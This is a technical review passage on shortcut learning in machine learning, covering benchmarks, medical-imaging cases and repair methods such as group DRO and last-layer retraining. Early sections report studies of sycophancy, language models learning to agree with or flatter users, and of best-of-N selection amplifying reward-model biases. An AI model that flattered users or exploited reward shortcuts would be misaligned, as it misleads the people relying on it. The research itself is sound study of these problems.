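A weak bias in a reward model can also have larger effects when developers use that model to improve another. In the simplest method, they generate N responses from a language model and keep the one with the highest reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats N as a measure of optimisation pressure, since a larger N selects responses from further into the tail of high rewards. If longer responses get slightly higher rewards, they will make up a growing share of that tail as N increases. Long responses can therefore become common even if the shortcut in the preference data is weak.

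### Adding pairs of equal quality

DPO has no separate reward model, but it can learn the same shortcuts. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analyse DPO for a simplified class of models in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. A model can learn a shortcut because it predicts the preferred response directly, or because it correlates with the intended features and the model partly relies on it in their place. Both effects come from the distribution of the data, so collecting more pairs from the same source does not remove them.

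The proposed fix is to add *ties*, pairs of equally good responses that differ only in the shortcut, and to randomly label one response in each pair as preferred. The shortcut is then right on half of these pairs, so adding 500 ties to 1,000 pairs with p = 0.9, for example, would lower p to 0.77. Besides diluting the correlation, ties should discourage the model from relying on the shortcut, because any consistent preference between the tied responses increases the loss.

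In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) varied the number of ties. In artificial data, adding 500 ties to 1,000 ordinary pairs raised accuracy from 71.0% to 81.1% on a test where the shortcut carried no information. On a test that matched the training data, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.2%. Removing the shortcut had to lower accuracy somewhat on this second test, because the intended features were noisy measures of quality and the shortcut contained some extra information about it.

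They then fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on two tasks. In one, the model recommended hotels, and details such as the building's age correlated with the correct choice. In the other, it chose the safer of two responses, and the safer one usually had more emojis. Ties helped most when the model strongly preferred one of the two equivalent responses. Accuracy on reversed tests was 92.1% for hotels and 68.4% for emojis with the 500 ties where this preference was strongest, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% with 500 ties chosen at random.

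### Flattery in preference data

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, is harder to trace to a single cue. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that in three preference datasets, the preferred responses are only somewhat more validating on average than the rejected ones, and in many pairs the two are equally validating. The largest differences often occur where agreeing with the user is appropriate, so part of the correlation between agreement and preference reflects good answers rather than flattery.

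*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) varies the amount of preference data instead of the strength of the cue. When the researchers trained a model with DPO, sycophancy rose with the number of randomly chosen pairs. It took at least 75,000 pairs to reach the full dataset's level, but the researchers could remove more than 70% of the data without reducing sycophancy. They conclude that the signal is spread thinly across the dataset, which makes it hard to filter out. By contrast, a model can learn a rare trigger phrase from a few hundred documents.

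Preference data may not be the main source of sycophancy, however. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures sycophancy at successive stages of training and finds that models have acquired much of it by the end of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Later preference training often had little or no effect on most benchmarks. For two of the three model families, sycophancy was about as common in the preference datasets as in the supervised ones, but the supervised datasets were much larger. For every model, the four most sycophantic datasets were supervised.

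## Benchmarks and the strengths they test

Matton and colleagues trained their models at several values of p, but most comparisons between training methods use a few standard test sets, each with a fixed mix of examples and so a fixed correlation strength. A score on one of these sets measures how well a method works at that strength, which may differ greatly from the strength of the shortcuts in a developer's own data.

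### The main test sets

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds and adapted two existing datasets, CelebA and MultiNLI, to test for shortcuts. MultiNLI contains sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) used a text-to-image model to generate pictures of dogs in different places. CivilComments contains online comments labeled for toxicity.

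| Benchmark | Task | Shortcut | Strength in training | Training data | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | p = 0.95 | 4,795 images | Worst-group accuracy |
| CelebA hair colour | Blond or dark hair | Gender | Not controlled; 0.9% of images show blond men | 162,770 photographs | Worst-group accuracy |
| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences | Negation words | Not controlled; 0.7% of pairs combine entailment with negation | 206,175 pairs | Worst-group accuracy |
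| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Mention of a demographic group | Not controlled | Online comments | Worst-group accuracy |
| Biased MNIST | Ten digits | Colour | p of about 0.95 to 0.995 | 60,000 images | Accuracy on counterexamples or a balanced test |
| Biased CIFAR-10 | Ten kinds of object | Type of image corruption | p of about 0.95 to 0.995 | 50,000 images | Accuracy on counterexamples or a balanced test |
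| Spawrious, one-to-one | Four dog breeds | Background | Cue in 97% or 87% of images and always right | 152,064 images across all versions, including tests | Accuracy with backgrounds swapped |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | Four dog breeds | Background | Full correlation between pairs of breeds and pairs of backgrounds | As above | Accuracy with backgrounds swapped |

The percentages for CelebA and MultiNLI are the size of the smallest group, not the share of counterexamples. In CelebA, for example, the smallest group is blond men, but the rule "women are blond and men are not" also fails on every dark-haired woman. The biased MNIST sets in the table have correct labels, unlike the Colored MNIST of Arjovsky and colleagues.

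In the one-to-one version of Spawrious, an image dataset of four dog breeds, no training picture shows a dog against another breed's background. In one training batch, 97% of the pictures of each breed have that breed's own background, such as desert for bulldogs, and the other 3% have a background that all four breeds share. In the second batch, the shares are 87% and 13%. A model that followed the background and guessed on the shared one would be right on about 98% of the first batch and 90% of the second. To classify the shared-background pictures reliably, a model has to use the dog itself.

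In the many-to-many version, two breeds share two backgrounds, and the other two breeds share two different backgrounds. In the two batches combined, the background narrows the choice to two breeds but does not distinguish between them.

### Building Waterbirds

Waterbirds is a composite, so its makers could choose p directly. Sagawa and colleagues built it as follows.

1. They took photographs from a collection of 200 bird species that comes with an outline of each bird.
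2. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds.
3. They cut each bird out along its outline.
4. They pasted it onto a photograph of an ocean or lake, or of a bamboo or broadleaf forest.
5. In the training set, they gave 95% of the birds in each class the matching background and 5% the other one.
6. In the validation and test sets, they split each class equally between the two backgrounds.

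Landbirds are more common in the Waterbirds training set, so its smallest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 images. The test set splits each bird type evenly between land and water backgrounds, because keeping the training proportions would have left too few waterbirds on land to measure accuracy well.

Balancing the validation set gives researchers more counterexamples to use when they choose settings such as the length of training. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) reports that the set has 1,199 images, so about 600 are counterexamples, compared with 240 in the training set. With the training proportions, it would have had about 60, including some 14 waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues warn that choosing settings by worst-group accuracy would probably be harder and noisier with an unbalanced validation set, which is what most developers would have.

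Average accuracy on Waterbirds also needs careful interpretation. Sagawa and colleagues weight the four groups by their share of the training set, so their average estimates accuracy on test data with the same spurious correlation as the training data, even though the actual test images are balanced. Their ordinary network had an average accuracy of 97.3% by this measure and an accuracy of 60.0% on its worst group.

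The 60.0% figure also depends on how the model was trained, not just on p = 0.95. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 6.7% when stopped after a single pass through the data, and 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights. Kirichenko and colleagues later reported 73.8% at the same correlation strength. An improvement over ordinary training therefore means little unless both methods were tuned equally carefully.

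### Accuracy as the strength changes

In *On the Effect of Key Factors in Spurious Correlation*, Wang and Wang (2024) made a version of Waterbirds with adjustable correlation strength p. They balanced the two classes, shrank the birds to 15% of the image and rotated them slightly. They trained three image networks at values of p between 0.5 and 1, with ten runs each, and measured accuracy on a balanced test.

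Accuracy rose steeply as the correlation strength p fell from just below 1, then levelled off well before p reached 0.5. Average accuracy over eight strengths from 0.8 to 0.999 was 65.5% for ResNet-18, 68.7% for VGG-16 and 60.6% for AlexNet. Guessing would give 50%. Results varied by about 7 to 11 points around these averages, while two repair methods raised the averages by 0.3 to 3.8 points, so the choice of strength can affect a score more than the choice of method.

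Their theory predicts this shape. It describes each feature as a number that follows a normal distribution around one of two centres, with a separability m. A classifier that saw only this number could identify the feature's value with probability Φ(√m). Let m_c be the separability of the bird and m_s that of the background. The best linear classifier then gives the background a relative weight τ that solves

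$$\tau=\tanh\!\left(\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\frac{m_c m_s\tau}{m_c+m_s\tau^2}\right),$$

and its accuracy on a balanced test is

$$\tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_c+\tau m_s}{\sqrt{m_c+\tau^2m_s}}\right)+\tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_c-\tau m_s}{\sqrt{m_c+\tau^2m_s}}\right).$$

The first Φ is the accuracy where bird and background agree, and the second is the accuracy on counterexamples. The table gives these accuracies for two equally separable features with m = 5.

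| p | Accuracy on a balanced test | Accuracy on counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 0.80 | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| 0.90 | 97.9% | 96.3% |
| 0.95 | 97.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.99 | 93.7% | 87.6% |
| 0.999 | 82.7% | 65.5% |

In this example, going from 1 to 10 counterexamples per 1,000 raises balanced accuracy by 11 points, while going from 100 to 200 raises it by half a point. Wang and Wang also prove an upper limit on how quickly accuracy can change with p. The limit is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 1,000 at p = 0.999.

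To compare the theory with real networks, they used the measured accuracies at p = 0.9 and p = 0.999 to solve for the two separabilities, then predicted accuracy at other strengths. The predicted curve was close to the measured one for ResNet-18 and VGG-16 but not for AlexNet, which they attribute to AlexNet's limited capacity. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two measured points already fix the steep part of the curve and the prediction is mainly tested below p = 0.9, where accuracy changes least. The theory also describes an ideal linear classifier, so if a network relied on the background more than that classifier would, the estimated separabilities would absorb the difference.

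If the shortcut is far more separable than the intended feature, the equation for τ can have three solutions when p is above about 0.98. The theory then makes no single prediction in this range, which includes many of the biased MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets.

### Are real shortcuts weaker?

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, object that popular benchmarks have much stronger and more widespread shortcuts than real data. They measure two quantities. The *magnitude* of a shortcut value, such as a water background, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the labels in the whole dataset and the labels among examples with that value. With two balanced classes and a shortcut that is equally reliable in both, this equals

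$$-\tfrac12\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big),$$

which is 0.83 at p = 0.95. Their *prevalence* is the share of examples whose shortcut value has a magnitude above a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.1 corresponds to p of about 0.71 in a balanced dataset.

The constructed benchmarks had a prevalence of 1 at that threshold, compared with 0.08 for gender and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and 0.15 for race and predicted risk in COMPAS, a set of US reoffending scores. A skateboard is a fairly strong sign that the person in a photograph is male, but most photographs have no skateboard, and its absence is little help in predicting gender. Kuang and colleagues prove that two opposite shortcut values can both be highly predictive only if each is about as common as the label it predicts, a condition they consider unusual in real data.

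This difference can reverse the ranking of methods. Kuang and colleagues made versions of coloured MNIST and corrupted CIFAR-10 with different kinds of bias, then compared ordinary training with four corrective methods that do not need shortcut labels. The table gives accuracy on counterexamples.

| Bias in the training data | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, four repairs | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, four repairs |
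|---|---|---|---|---|
| High magnitude, high prevalence | 48.5% | 65.6–68.3% | 29.4% | 31.5–36.0% |
| High magnitude, low prevalence | 85.2% | 58.0–80.0% | 55.9% | 47.7–52.5% |
| Low magnitude, low prevalence | 91.1% | 68.4–83.6% | 62.5% | 52.1–56.6% |

All four repairs helped in the first row, which resembles the usual benchmarks, and hurt in the other two. On MNIST data with no bias at all, ordinary training reached 94.1% accuracy, while the repairs reached 70.2% to 84.1%. These repairs train a helper model meant to learn the shortcut, then give more weight to examples the helper gets wrong. When few examples contain a strong cue, the helper also learns the intended feature, and the repair gives little weight to the many neutral examples that are most useful for learning that feature.

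This is good evidence against choosing such a repair based on its Waterbirds or biased MNIST scores. It is weaker evidence about what real shortcuts are usually like, because the two main figures each come from a single pair of attributes in one dataset. CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments are also real data, so the objection does not apply equally to every benchmark. Some real datasets, such as chest X-rays from several hospitals, do have a shortcut that is both strong and widespread.

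### Pneumonia rates at different hospitals

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) uses 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of X-rays with signs of pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. If we pool the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays and treat the hospital as the shortcut, the shortcut's magnitude by Kuang and colleagues' formula is 0.16 for Mount Sinai and 0.13 for the NIH. Both exceed the threshold, so the shortcut's prevalence is 1, as in the constructed benchmarks.

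A network trained on the pooled data had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Ranking patients at the two hospitals by hospital alone gave 0.861. Pooling may still have been worthwhile, since networks trained on each hospital's data alone scored only 0.725 and 0.756 on the Indiana X-rays.

Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the shortcut by changing how pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. Because pneumonia is rare in these groups, p would barely change, so the table instead gives the p at which a shortcut in a balanced dataset would produce the same difference in log-odds.

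| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Equivalent p | AUROC, same hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.91 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.76 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.76 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.91 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the difference between the hospitals' rates grew, the network scored higher on familiar data but the same or worse on new data. The gain on familiar data is about what an ideal learner would achieve. If we take 0.739 as the AUROC from the lungs alone and apply the same normal approximation as for the language models, we get an AUROC of 0.83 at an equivalent p of 0.76 and 0.87 at 0.91. The measured averages for the two directions are also 0.83 and 0.87.

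The loss in Indiana is harder to explain. An ideal learner that treated Indiana as one unfamiliar hospital would add the same amount to every patient's score, so the ranking would not change. The networks may have treated some Indiana images as more like Mount Sinai's than other Indiana images, or learned less about the lungs. The loss is also less certain, because the Indiana data had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals for the balanced and most unequal groups overlap.

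A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Training on a single hospital's images would not necessarily remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia rates in the two differed (41.1% and 32.8%). The departments used scanners from different manufacturers.

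### Natural shortcuts in sound

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, also used cues that occur together in real recordings, but only at full correlation. They trained classifiers to recognise five sounds. In each biased training set, every clip of one sound also contained a second sound, as in laughter with applause, that was absent from the other four classes. They tested each classifier on clips of the first sound with and without the second.

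| Target sound | Accompanying sound | Recall with it | Recall without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 |
| Bird | Wind | 0.889 | 0.713 |
| Car | Male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 |
| Liquid | Female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 |
| Dog | Clock | 0.791 | 0.797 |

Recall here is the average of recall on the target class and recall on all other clips together, so guessing gives 0.5. The classifier for liquids lost most of its ability to recognise them when no woman was speaking. The classifier for dogs showed no sign of using the clock, so a perfect correlation between natural cues is not always enough to produce a shortcut. Barking may be easier to extract than ticking, but Bolaños and colleagues did not test this. With about 50 test clips per class, they could also have missed a small effect.

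### Which benchmarks still separate methods

A benchmark is useful for comparing methods only if their scores differ and leave room for improvement. Kuang and colleagues report worst-group accuracy on three real datasets for four methods: ordinary training, a repair called Just Train Twice, the same repair with their own correction, and group DRO, which uses group labels to minimise the loss on the worst group.

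| Dataset | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | With correction | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 76.4% | 73.0% | 75.7% | 78.7% |
| CivilComments | 50.9% | 59.5% | 65.9% | 80.2% |
| CelebA | 45.6% | 73.1% | 81.6% | 91.5% |

The methods perform similarly on MultiNLI, where both versions of the repair did slightly worse than ordinary training. On CelebA and CivilComments, the gaps between group DRO and the best method without group labels were 10 and 14 points, respectively. Methods with group labels have little room for improvement on CelebA, because worst-group accuracy can't exceed average accuracy, and group DRO's average was only 92.0%. They also have little room on Waterbirds, where Sagawa and colleagues had already reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% in 2019.

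Spawrious was harder when Lynch and colleagues introduced it. With a ResNet-18, six methods averaged between 60.6% and 71.9% across its six versions, and no method passed 70% on the hardest version even with the larger ResNet-50. These scores date from 2023, so they do not show how much current models could still improve.

The easy, medium and hard levels of Spawrious have identical background shares and differ only in which dog breeds are paired with which backgrounds. A ResNet-18 with ordinary training scored 72.5% on the easy many-to-many version and 47.0% on the hard one. Lynch and colleagues chose the levels by trial and error and offer no theory of why some pairings are harder.

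## Repairs that use the counterexamples in the training data

When p is below 1, a developer can repair a model by giving the counterexamples more influence. Some methods need shortcut labels, which record each example's shortcut value, such as whether a photograph shows grass or sand. Others try to find the counterexamples without these labels, or change the training settings so that the counterexamples have a larger effect.

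### Balancing the groups

Suppose someone has recorded the background of all 1,000 photographs of cows and camels. *Subsampling* keeps 25 photographs from each of the four groups, because the two smallest groups have only 25, and discards the other 900. *Reweighting* keeps every photograph but multiplies the loss on each counterexample by 475/25 = 19. Apart from a constant factor, the reweighted loss is

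$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{g=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(f(x_i),y_i),$$

where m is the number of groups and n_g is the number of examples in group g.

Both methods bring p down to 0.5, so the log-odds rule gives the background no weight. Both also shrink the training set, at least in effect. Even with reweighting, the average depends heavily on 50 photographs, which makes it less stable than an equally weighted average over 1,000. Statisticians measure this loss with an effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For reweighting, it equals 4p(1 − p) times the number of photographs.

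| p | Weight on each counterexample | Photographs kept by subsampling | Effective sample size after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 400 | 640 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 200 | 360 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 100 | 190 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 20 | 40 |

Reweighting looks better in the table, but it often has little effect on large networks. As Sagawa and colleagues explain, a network that fits every training example has almost no loss left in any group, so multiplying a group's loss by 19 makes little difference. Developers therefore have to stop training early or penalise large weights. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) found that reweighted networks got worse on several datasets as training continued. Subsampling is less vulnerable to this problem because the background doesn't help a network fit a balanced set.

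Subsampling Waterbirds leaves only 224 of its 4,795 images, but in the scores collected by Kirichenko and colleagues, worst-group accuracy was 89.1% with subsampling and 74.9% with ordinary training. The networks were pretrained, so they probably needed the 224 images mainly to learn which of their existing features to use. On MultiNLI, subsampling leaves about 9,100 of 206,175 sentence pairs, and the gain was only three points.

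*Progressive data expansion* is a compromise between subsampling and using all the data. The developer first trains the network on a small balanced subset, then adds the other examples a few at a time. While the data are balanced, the shortcut doesn't reduce the gradient for the intended feature. The added examples bring the correlation back, but by then the network should have fewer errors left that the shortcut could correct.

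### Minimising the worst group's loss

Giving every group the same weight does not give every group the same accuracy, because some groups are harder to learn. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts the weights during training. It looks for the model with the lowest loss on its worst group:

$$\min_f\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

An earlier algorithm focused on whichever group had the highest loss at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their version gives each group a weight q_g and changes the weights gradually:

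1. Measure the average loss L_g of each group in a batch of examples.
2. Multiply each q_g by exp(ηL_g), where η controls how quickly the weights change, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Take a gradient step to reduce the weighted loss, the sum of q_g L_g over the groups.

If the loss were 2 for cows on sand and 0.1 for each of the other groups, and η were 0.01, the weight of cows on sand relative to each other group would grow by about 1.9% per step, or almost sevenfold in 100 steps. The extra calculations add less than 5% to the training time.

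Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley, some set of fixed weights leads to the same solution as group DRO. The loss of a neural network is not convex, and they give a non-convex example with two data points in which every choice of weights leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0, although 0.6 is achievable.

Group DRO has the same weakness as reweighting when a network memorises its training data. The table gives worst-group accuracy on three benchmarks.

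| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, usual settings | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, usual settings | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

With the usual settings, group DRO made no difference on CelebA because the network already classified every group in the training set almost perfectly. Stopping training early prevented this near-perfect fit, so the algorithm had to favour some groups over others.

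Small groups remain a problem even then. In a Waterbirds network trained with a strong penalty on large weights, accuracy fell 15.4 points from training to testing on the smallest group and 1.0 point on the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that the developer chooses. In the running example, this adds 0.05C for a group of 475 photographs and 0.20C for a group of 25. At p = 0.99, where the smallest groups have five photographs, it adds 0.45C to their loss.

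This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. If C was too large, performance improved on the smallest groups but worsened on the larger ones.

### Retraining only the last layer

Because the intended feature is usually still decodable after ordinary training if p is below 1, Kirichenko and colleagues' repair, *deep feature reweighting*, changes only how the last layer uses the features:

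1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the training data.
2. Remove its last layer, run a balanced set of examples through the rest of the network, and record the resulting activations h(x).
3. Fit a new last layer to these activations.
4. Repeat the fit with ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

With two classes coded as y = +1 and y = −1, the new layer has weights w and an offset b that minimise

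$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln\!\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot h(x_i)+b)}\right)+\lambda\sum_j|w_j|,$$

where m is now the number of balanced examples. The second term sets many of the weights to zero. This is useful for Waterbirds, where the network has 2,048 activations but the balanced set has only about 500 images. Without this term, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7%.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested the repair at several correlation strengths on coloured digits grouped into five classes. With no correlation (p = 0.2), ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 94.5%.

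| p | Ordinary training | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 0.90 | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 0.95 | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 0.995 | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 77.3% |

As p rises, reliance on colour ruins the original predictions long before the network loses its ability to represent the digits. But the repairs used many counterexamples from outside the training set. At p = 0.995, the training set has only about 270, while the separate validation set used for the repairs has about 6,000 randomly coloured images, roughly 4,800 of them counterexamples. The right-hand column therefore shows what the network had learned, rather than how well a developer could repair it with the 270 counterexamples in the training set.

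Kirichenko and colleagues also tried the repair without extra data on four benchmarks. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Data for the new last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Balanced subset of the training set | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| Same, but with the smallest groups left out of step 1 | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |
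| Balanced subset of the validation set | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

Reusing the training set for the last layer was less effective, probably because the network had memorised some of those examples, which made their activations unlike those of new examples. Leaving the smallest groups out of the original training and using them only to train the last layer gave better results on three of the four benchmarks. A developer with few counterexamples may therefore get better results by saving them for this step.

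Izmailov and colleagues used last-layer retraining to find out what group DRO changes in a network. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. After they retrained the last layer of both networks, the scores were 91.1% and 90.0%, respectively. With retrained last layers, none of the robust training methods they tried beat ordinary training by more than one or two points on any of their datasets. Most of group DRO's benefit therefore seems to come from a better last layer rather than better features.

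*Complexity Matters* reports how retraining changes the last-layer weights. In the parity task, the average weight on the shortcut neurons fell from 0.97 to 0.01 after retraining on balanced data, while the average on the intended neurons fell from 1.53 to 0.57. Retraining on the original, correlated data reduced the average on the shortcut neurons only to 0.16.

Retraining the last layer can't supply features that the network lacks. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds from random weights, this repair raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%. A pretrained network that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7% with just a new last layer. Izmailov and colleagues later got 94% the same way from a larger pretrained network, and they advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of how well a method learns features. On CelebA, which has far more training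 images, the repair reached 85.0% even without pretraining.

Results on medical images are less encouraging. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that retraining the last layer can improve accuracy on the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to shortcuts. Izmailov and colleagues found that retraining the last layer often failed to improve the original network on chest X-rays in which most patients with a collapsed lung also had a chest drain.

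### Finding counterexamples from early errors

Most datasets have no shortcut labels. *Just Train Twice* uses a network's mistakes instead. The developer trains one network for a short time and collects the training examples that it gets wrong, a set called E. A second network then trains on all the data, with extra weight λ on the examples in E:

$$\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

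If the first network has learned only the background, E contains exactly the 50 counterexamples, and λ = 19 balances the groups. But if it has also learned something about the animals, it might misclassify 30 counterexamples and 30 other photographs. With λ = 19, the other photographs would have a total weight of 1,490 and the counterexamples 590, so p would fall only to 0.72. If E contains 10 counterexamples and 90 blurry photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, p is still 0.92.

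*Learning from Failure* trains two networks side by side. One uses a loss that encourages it to keep learning from the examples it already finds easy,

$$\frac{1-P_y^{\,r}}{r},$$

where P_y is the probability it gives to the correct label and r is a constant between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the usual cross-entropy gradient multiplied by P_y^r, so examples that the network gets badly wrong have little influence. The other network gives each example the weight

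$$\frac{\ell_{\text{easy}}}{\ell_{\text{easy}}+\ell_{\text{other}}},$$

where the two losses are the ordinary cross-entropy losses of the two networks. A cow on sand might have a loss of 3 in the easy network and 0.5 in the other, which gives it a weight of 0.86. A cow on grass with losses of 0.05 and 0.5 would have a weight of 0.09.

Neither method uses shortcut labels to train the final network, but researchers usually use labelled validation data to choose settings such as λ and when to stop training. With settings chosen this way, Just Train Twice reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA in the scores that Kirichenko and colleagues collected. Retraining the last layer on the same kind of validation data gave 92.9% and 88.3%, so using labelled examples only to choose settings seems wasteful.

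*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) also uses shortcut labels only for validation, but it weights each training example individually by how well it matches a reference distribution. It had higher worst-group accuracy on coloured digits, Waterbirds and CelebA than the other methods with the same information, and it equalled or beat several methods that use shortcut labels for the whole training set. On Waterbirds, the method gave high weights to counterexamples, but also fairly high weights to images whose backgrounds were hard to classify as land or water. The comparison used standard benchmarks, so it does not show how the ranking would change with p.

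### When the network learns both features together

A network's early errors identify counterexamples only if it learns the shortcut well before the intended feature. Qiu and colleagues tested this assumption on their 60,000 staircase examples and their images of cats and dogs with cars and trucks. In both datasets, the shortcut was only somewhat easier to learn than the intended feature, and the network learned both at the same time.

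They stopped the first network after each pass through the data and compared the set of examples it flagged, A, with the true counterexamples, B, using the Jaccard score

$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

A perfect match scores 1. A method that flags 100 photographs, including 40 of the 50 counterexamples, would score 40/110 = 0.36. On the parity task and other datasets with a much easier shortcut, Just Train Twice and a similar method were good at finding the counterexamples. On the staircase and cat-and-dog datasets, their scores stayed below 0.5 at every stopping point.

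Qiu and colleagues then compared four repairs that try to identify counterexamples using a network from early in training. The table gives accuracy on balanced data, converted from the correlations they report.

| Training method | Staircase | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced data from the start | 88% | 85% |
| Ordinary training on correlated data | 78% | 69% |
| Four repairs based on an early network | 35–64% | 39–58% |
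| Retraining the last layer on balanced data | 81% | 78% |

All four repairs did worse than ordinary training on both datasets, and some did worse than guessing. Retraining the last layer helped, but it had the advantage of balanced data. Kuang and colleagues also found that repairs of this type lowered accuracy when the shortcut was less widespread.

Early-error methods are therefore most suitable when p is high and the shortcut is much easier to learn than the intended feature. Developers can't easily tell whether this holds without checking a sample of the flagged examples.

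### Large learning rates

Some training settings give counterexamples more influence without requiring anyone to identify them. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues trained networks at many learning rates until they fitted every training example. Accuracy on balanced tests generally rose with the learning rate, up to the rate at which training became unstable.

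| Task | p | Network | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0.975 | Fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Coloured digits | 0.975 | ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Faint digit beside a bright one | 0.975 | ResNet-50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| Object paired with a digit | 0.90 | ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| Parity of bits | 0.90 | Fully connected | 55.3% | 85.7% |

These ranges are larger than the differences between many repair methods, so a new method may beat ordinary training only because the learning rate for ordinary training was poorly chosen.

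Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to confident errors on counterexamples. Early in training, the network mostly follows the shortcut. A large learning rate makes its scores grow quickly, so it becomes very confident about both its correct and its incorrect predictions. If k is the factor by which the scores have grown, the ratio of the loss on counterexamples to the loss on other examples grows in proportion to

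$$k\,e^{\alpha k},$$

where α is a positive constant. Counterexamples then dominate the loss even though they are rare, much as if the developer had reweighted the data.

In the running example with p = 0.95, the calibrated background score is 2.94. If a large step takes the score to 6, counterexamples supply more than 95% of the gradient, and nearly all of it lowers the weight on the background. The total push towards the animal is then 0.052, compared with 0.095 at the calibrated score, so overshooting seems to help mainly by weakening the shortcut. A small learning rate makes overshooting less likely, and the network can keep the shortcut while it memorises the counterexamples.

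Balanced accuracy was strongly correlated with the largest share of a batch's loss that came from counterexamples during training. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the learning rate affects many other things. Other settings also helped. On coloured digits, changing only the batch size, the momentum or the weight penalty gave best results of between 89.7% and 91.2%, compared with 92.2% for the learning rate. Combining a high learning rate with a weight penalty gave about 94%.

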